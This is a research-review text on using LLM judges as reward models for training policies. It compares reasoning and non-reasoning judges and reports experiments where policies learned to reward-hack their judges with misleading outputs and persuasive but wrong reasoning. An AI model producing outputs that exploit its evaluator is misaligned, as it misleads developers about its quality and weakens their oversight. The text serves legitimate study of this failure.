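Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer is different from having the judge reason for itself. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether answers were correct, with and without showing them the reasoning behind each answer. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw only the answers and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning, so its verdicts became much less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger judge, used the reasoning to find errors, and its accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers. The judges also reacted to how smoothly the reasoning read. On another sample, inserting four true but irrelevant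 statements at the start of the reasoning cut the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%. Tu and colleagues had the judges give direct verdicts, so we don't know whether thinking would have protected them. At least with a weak judge, a training system that doesn't need to grade the policy's reasoning would do better to remove it before judging, because the policy may otherwise learn to write convincing reasoning for wrong answers.

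### Larger judges and numerical scores

The Qwen3 comparisons used small models from one family, and the judges only had to choose between two responses. The results may not apply to pointwise scoring or to larger judges, which may already get most comparisons right without thinking.

The tool-planning benchmark by Verma and colleagues, which uses code to compute its reference scores, tests a larger judge that gives numerical scores. The judge, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B, gave each plan a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria. The team switched its thinking on and off for plans from four models at three levels of difficulty, with and without a correct plan for the judge to consult. Across the 24 comparisons, thinking changed agreement with the reference scores by at most 0.3 percentage points. Verma and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B judges well because of its training, not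 the compute it spends on each judgment.

The task may not have required much thinking. When the prompt included a correct plan, the judge mostly had to compare two lists of tool calls. Without a correct plan, the prompt made 1 the default score, which pushed all the judges towards similar verdicts. QwQ-32B was also built to reason before it answers, so turning its thinking off may be less clear-cut than it is for Qwen3.

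The *Reward Reasoning Model* results suggest that thinking helps large judges without references less consistently. The 32B judge trained to reason beat the direct judge on reasoning questions but lost to it on difficult chat questions, where thinking had helped the untrained 4B Qwen3 judge a lot. The 32B judges were trained separately, so the reversal could come from their training, their size, or both.

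The tool-planning experiment also does not settle how thinking would affect GRPO, because it averages over thousands of plans rather than comparing responses within a group.

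## Training a policy on reasoning judges: the Meta and Yale experiment

Thinking often makes a judge more accurate, but a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy alone can be a poor predictor of the trained policy's performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls benchmark accuracy a prerequisite for strong training, but not a guarantee of it. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained policies on rewards from judges with and without thinking to find out which judges train better policies.

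Accuracy tests use a fixed set of responses, whereas a policy in training changes its responses in whatever way raises the reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a quirk that makes the judge give it a 9 when it deserves a 2. This hardly affects the judge's accuracy on a test. But if the other seven responses in its GRPO group each get a 6, the quirky one has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38, so the update makes the quirk more common. After enough updates, most of the policy's responses might have it, and a judge that did very well on the test would be wrong most of the time.

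### A model as the reference standard

To notice this, the researchers need a second judge whose scores aren't used as rewards. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as this reference judge, which they call the "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores from 0 to 9, used those judges to train policies, and then had the reference judge score the policies. The design follows a 2023 study of reward models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Because every smaller judge learns from the same reference, differences between the policies don't come from judges having learned different standards.

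The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the training data contained about 164,000 scored examples. The non-reasoning judges learned through supervised fine-tuning to write the score straight away. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's thinking traces and scores (distillation), and then trained with GRPO.

The team then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 117,000 other prompts for up to 1,200 steps. Each policy's reward was the judge's expected score, not the single score the judge wrote. During training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored each policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

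A full run took about 120 hours. With a reasoning judge, it used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge, so the team limited reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters.

### A reward for coming close

In the GRPO stage, the reasoning judge gets a reward for each score it writes:

r = −1 if the score is invalid

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81 otherwise

Here ŝ is the judge's score and s is the reference judge's. The largest possible error is 9, and 81 is its square. An error of 2 therefore gives 1 − 4/81, or about 0.95:

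| Judge's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 |
| Off by 1 | 0.99 |
| Off by 2 | 0.95 |
| Off by 5 | 0.69 |
| Off by 9 | 0 |
| Invalid score | −1 |

Moderate errors reduce the reward very little. If the reference scores were spread evenly from 0 to 9, a judge that always wrote 5 would get an average reward of about 0.90. An invalid score gets a reward at least 1 lower than any valid score would.

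GRPO turns this difference into a strong push towards the right format. Suppose a judge writes four judgments of the same response. Three are valid, with errors of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the advantages when the fourth is invalid and when it is valid but off by 3:

| Judgment | Advantage if the fourth is invalid | Advantage if the fourth is off by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.60 | +1.00 |
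| Off by 1 | +0.59 | +0.71 |
| Off by 2 | +0.54 | −0.14 |
| Fourth judgment | −1.73 | −1.57 |

When a group contains an invalid judgment, the update encourages the exact score and the one that is off by 2 almost equally, so the judge learns mainly to avoid invalid output. When every judgment in the group is valid, GRPO divides by a much smaller standard deviation, so the update favors the more accurate score more strongly.

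After distillation, 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself or never stopped. At that rate, many groups would contain at least one malformed output. Liu and colleagues report that the GRPO stage helped mainly by cutting the rate to under 1%. It did so without a separate format reward like *JudgeLRM*'s.

### Similar judges, very different policies

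Liu and colleagues first tested the judges on 738 examples, measuring agreement with the reference judge by Krippendorff's alpha (multiplied by 100 here). Before fine-tuning, thinking improved agreement at every size except 1.7B, where the model often skipped its reasoning trace. Fine-tuning greatly raised agreement and made the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges much smaller. The 14B non-reasoning judge rose from 41.7 to 87.8, slightly above the 4B reasoning judge's 85.9. Based on this test, a developer might well choose the 14B judge, which also doesn't need to write a trace for each response.

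Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum reward of 9 from their own judge. The reference judge's scores for the same policies rose at first and then fell, and all of these policies showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. A larger non-reasoning judge led to a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it.

Another common remedy is a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from the original model. The team tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14B judge and the Llama policy. The reference judge's scores fell at all four strengths.

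The policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also ended up earning nearly the maximum reward from their own judges, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smaller 1.7B reasoning judge, the reference judge's scores still fell after peaking, though they peaked higher and fell less than with the non-reasoning 1.7B judge.

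The Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge also did well on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to o3 at 92.4%. On hard prompts, many of them about software and mathematics, it scored only 39.1%, compared with 86.8% for o3. The Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

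Liu and colleagues read the policies' responses and found that high scores had come from misleading the judges rather than from better answers.

### What made the reasoning judges different

The team also trained policies on several variants of the judges. The last column describes the reference judge's scores for those policies:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
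|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, worse on average than with high |
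| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |

How often a judge agreed with the reference judge didn't determine how well its policies scored. The judge that agreed most often trained policies to which the reference judge gave low scores, while the 4B reasoning judge agreed less often but trained policies that the reference judge rated highly.

In the variant with rubrics, gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each prompt, and the non-reasoning judge used them in its own training and when it scored the policy. The rubrics raised the untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only 1.9 points after fine-tuning. They also didn't stop the reward hacking. Gunjal and colleagues' medical policies did improve with rubrics, but that experiment measured the policies on HealthBench and didn't track them with a separate judge throughout training.

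The results for reasoning effort are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b produce traces at low, medium and high effort, and trained a separate 8B judge on each set. The judges' own traces averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Judges trained on higher-effort traces had higher agreement and produced better-rated policies. But the low-effort judge had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with 164,000 or 165,000 for the others, because the team kept only the examples on which gpt-oss-120b's score matched its high-effort score. Some of the low-effort judge's weakness could therefore come from having less data.

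Judges trained without distillation still wrote a thinking trace, and the squared-error reward alone brought their agreement to 85.1 and 86.0. But the policies trained on them showed much the same reward hacking as those trained on non-reasoning judges. A Qwen3-4B judge in thinking mode, without fine-tuning, also produced little improvement in the reference judge's scores. So thinking alone doesn't explain why the main reasoning judges did so well.

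Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning, because it learns more from supervision on the reasoning steps than on the score alone. Another explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b also picks up its weaknesses. A policy that finds outputs its training judge overrates would then get high scores from the reference judge too. If the training judge had different weaknesses, the policy would exploit those and get low scores from the reference judge.

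Both explanations could be partly right, and the experiment can't distinguish between them because the same model supplied the traces and graded the policies. A useful further test would distil the judge from one reasoning model and have people and an unrelated reasoning model grade the policies.

### The same test with pairwise judges

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 8B pairwise judges and the Llama policy. Judge accuracy, measured against the reference judge's choices, was:

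| Judge | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Here fine-tuning narrowed the gap only slightly, from 5.2 to 4.8 points. The reasoning judge made about half as many errors as the other judge.

The policies behaved as they had with pointwise judges. The one trained on the reasoning judge scored well with the reference judge, while the other showed severe reward hacking. The first policy also scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, about the same as o3, but the warning about misleading outputs applies to these scores too.

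Comparing every pair takes many judge calls, which kept this experiment small. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a method that arranges 16 responses in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 judge calls instead of 120. Since every response appears once in first position and once in second, a judge's preference for one position should largely cancel out. But the signal is coarser. If the reward is the share of comparisons won, it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a mediocre response between two bad ones gets the maximum.

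### What a model's approval can show

When the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's score falls, the policy has very likely learned to exploit the training judge by producing responses that only that judge scores highly. When both scores rise, either the responses have improved or the two judges share a weakness.

A third judge may also be misled. GPT-4.1 comes from a separate line of models, was given different prompts and compared responses instead of scoring them, but it still overrated the Llama policy's outputs. Telling the judge what to look for may not prevent this either. The judges' prompt already included a warning about responses written to get a high score, and several further changes to it didn't stop gpt-oss-120b from being misled. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on such outputs, updating their prompts and rubrics during training, and combining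 several judges, but their experiment didn't test any of these as a way of training a policy.

A sudden jump in scores can also be a warning. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for hundreds of steps and then jumped, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. A developer who sees a similar jump should read some responses before assuming that the policy has become better at writing essays.

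### The opposite result in creative writing

In a later experiment, judges that didn't reason before giving a verdict trained better policies than judges that did. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained Qwen3 judges of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, to choose between two stories. Their reference judge was a 32B Qwen3 model that had learned from votes on Reddit stories and gave only a verdict. On held-out pairs, it chose the story with more votes 79% of the time.

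The policies learned through online DPO (direct preference optimization), which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy and makes the one the judge prefers more likely relative to the other. It uses the judge's choice without converting it to a numerical reward.

At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the non-thinking judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the non-thinking judges reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average gap was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, since the 95% interval excluded zero in only five of the eight settings.

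A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. In testing, a 4B thinking judge agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

The two experiments differ in task, training algorithm and reference judge, among other things. Raychev and colleagues also trained their thinking judges with GRPO and their other judges with supervised fine-tuning, so thinking wasn't the only difference between the two groups. Still, both results fit a pattern in which a policy gets its best ratings when the training judge resembles the reference judge. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the reference judge reasons, and the successful training judges had learned from its traces. In the story experiment, the reference judge gives only verdicts, and so did the training judges that did best.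 The thinking judges in the story experiment learned from verdicts alone, much like the undistilled judges that failed in the Meta and Yale experiment.

Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their reference judge and the judges without thinking share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models, but they haven't tested it. A different, larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred those from the policies trained without thinking in 42 cases, close to an even split.

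A policy could also earn high ratings with repetitive writing. In one setting, when the policy trained without thinking reached its peak rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

### Less accurate scores that teach more

A less accurate judge can also give GRPO more training signal. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on medical and science questions with rubrics. The judge either answered True or False for each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than True or False answers in all four settings where the team measured accuracy, but they trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produced fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more groups. The gains were small, at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

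The same team also varied whether the judge explained its verdict before giving it, afterwards or not at all. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge, explaining afterwards produced the best or joint-best policy in all eight comparisons. On one science test, the 1.5B policy scored 0.302 when the judge explained first, 0.340 when it didn't explain and 0.346 when it explained afterwards. Most of the gain over explaining first therefore came from dropping the early explanation, which fits the earlier finding that short explanations make small judges less accurate. The small further gain from a later explanation must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the order made little difference.

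These results also depend on a model's grading. The final grader was gpt-oss-120b, which policies had learned to mislead in the Meta and Yale experiment. It was also one of three models whose majority vote decided which judgments counted as accurate.

### Checks against people

No published study seems to have had people rate the Meta and Yale policies or repeated the comparison with human ratings as the final measure. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) that they have not measured how well their judge agrees with people.

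A few studies of other trained policies do include human ratings. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert annotators compared responses from a policy trained by reinforcement learning with those from the original model, without knowing which was which. A majority of annotators preferred the trained policy's response in 50.7% of cases and the original model's in 8.7%. A majority of four LLM judges preferred the trained policy's response in 63.3% of cases and the original model's in 13.3%. Both groups favored the trained policy overall, but there was no clear winner in about 41% of cases for the annotators, compared with 23% for the LLM judges.

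*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested a judge that rates how harmful responses are. The three authors rated 150 responses, most of them to users the policy could exploit, without seeing the judge's scores. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 between the judge and the authors, compared with 0.807 among the authors. The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the authors did, so they trust it more to track changes in harm during training than to measure the absolute level.

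These results show that an LLM judge can remain a reasonable measure after a policy has been trained, but they don't establish this for a different judge or policy. Developers have to check their own policy, preferably late in training, when it has had the most time to learn the judge's weaknesses. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) uses a sensible design for this. It gives 162 annotators the same comparison prompt as the judge and includes responses from the GRPO-trained policy, so that the annotators and the judge answer the same question.

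Reading a small random sample of a policy's responses can catch a widespread problem. If a tenth of the responses mislead the judge, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one that does, though the person reading the sample still has to recognise it.
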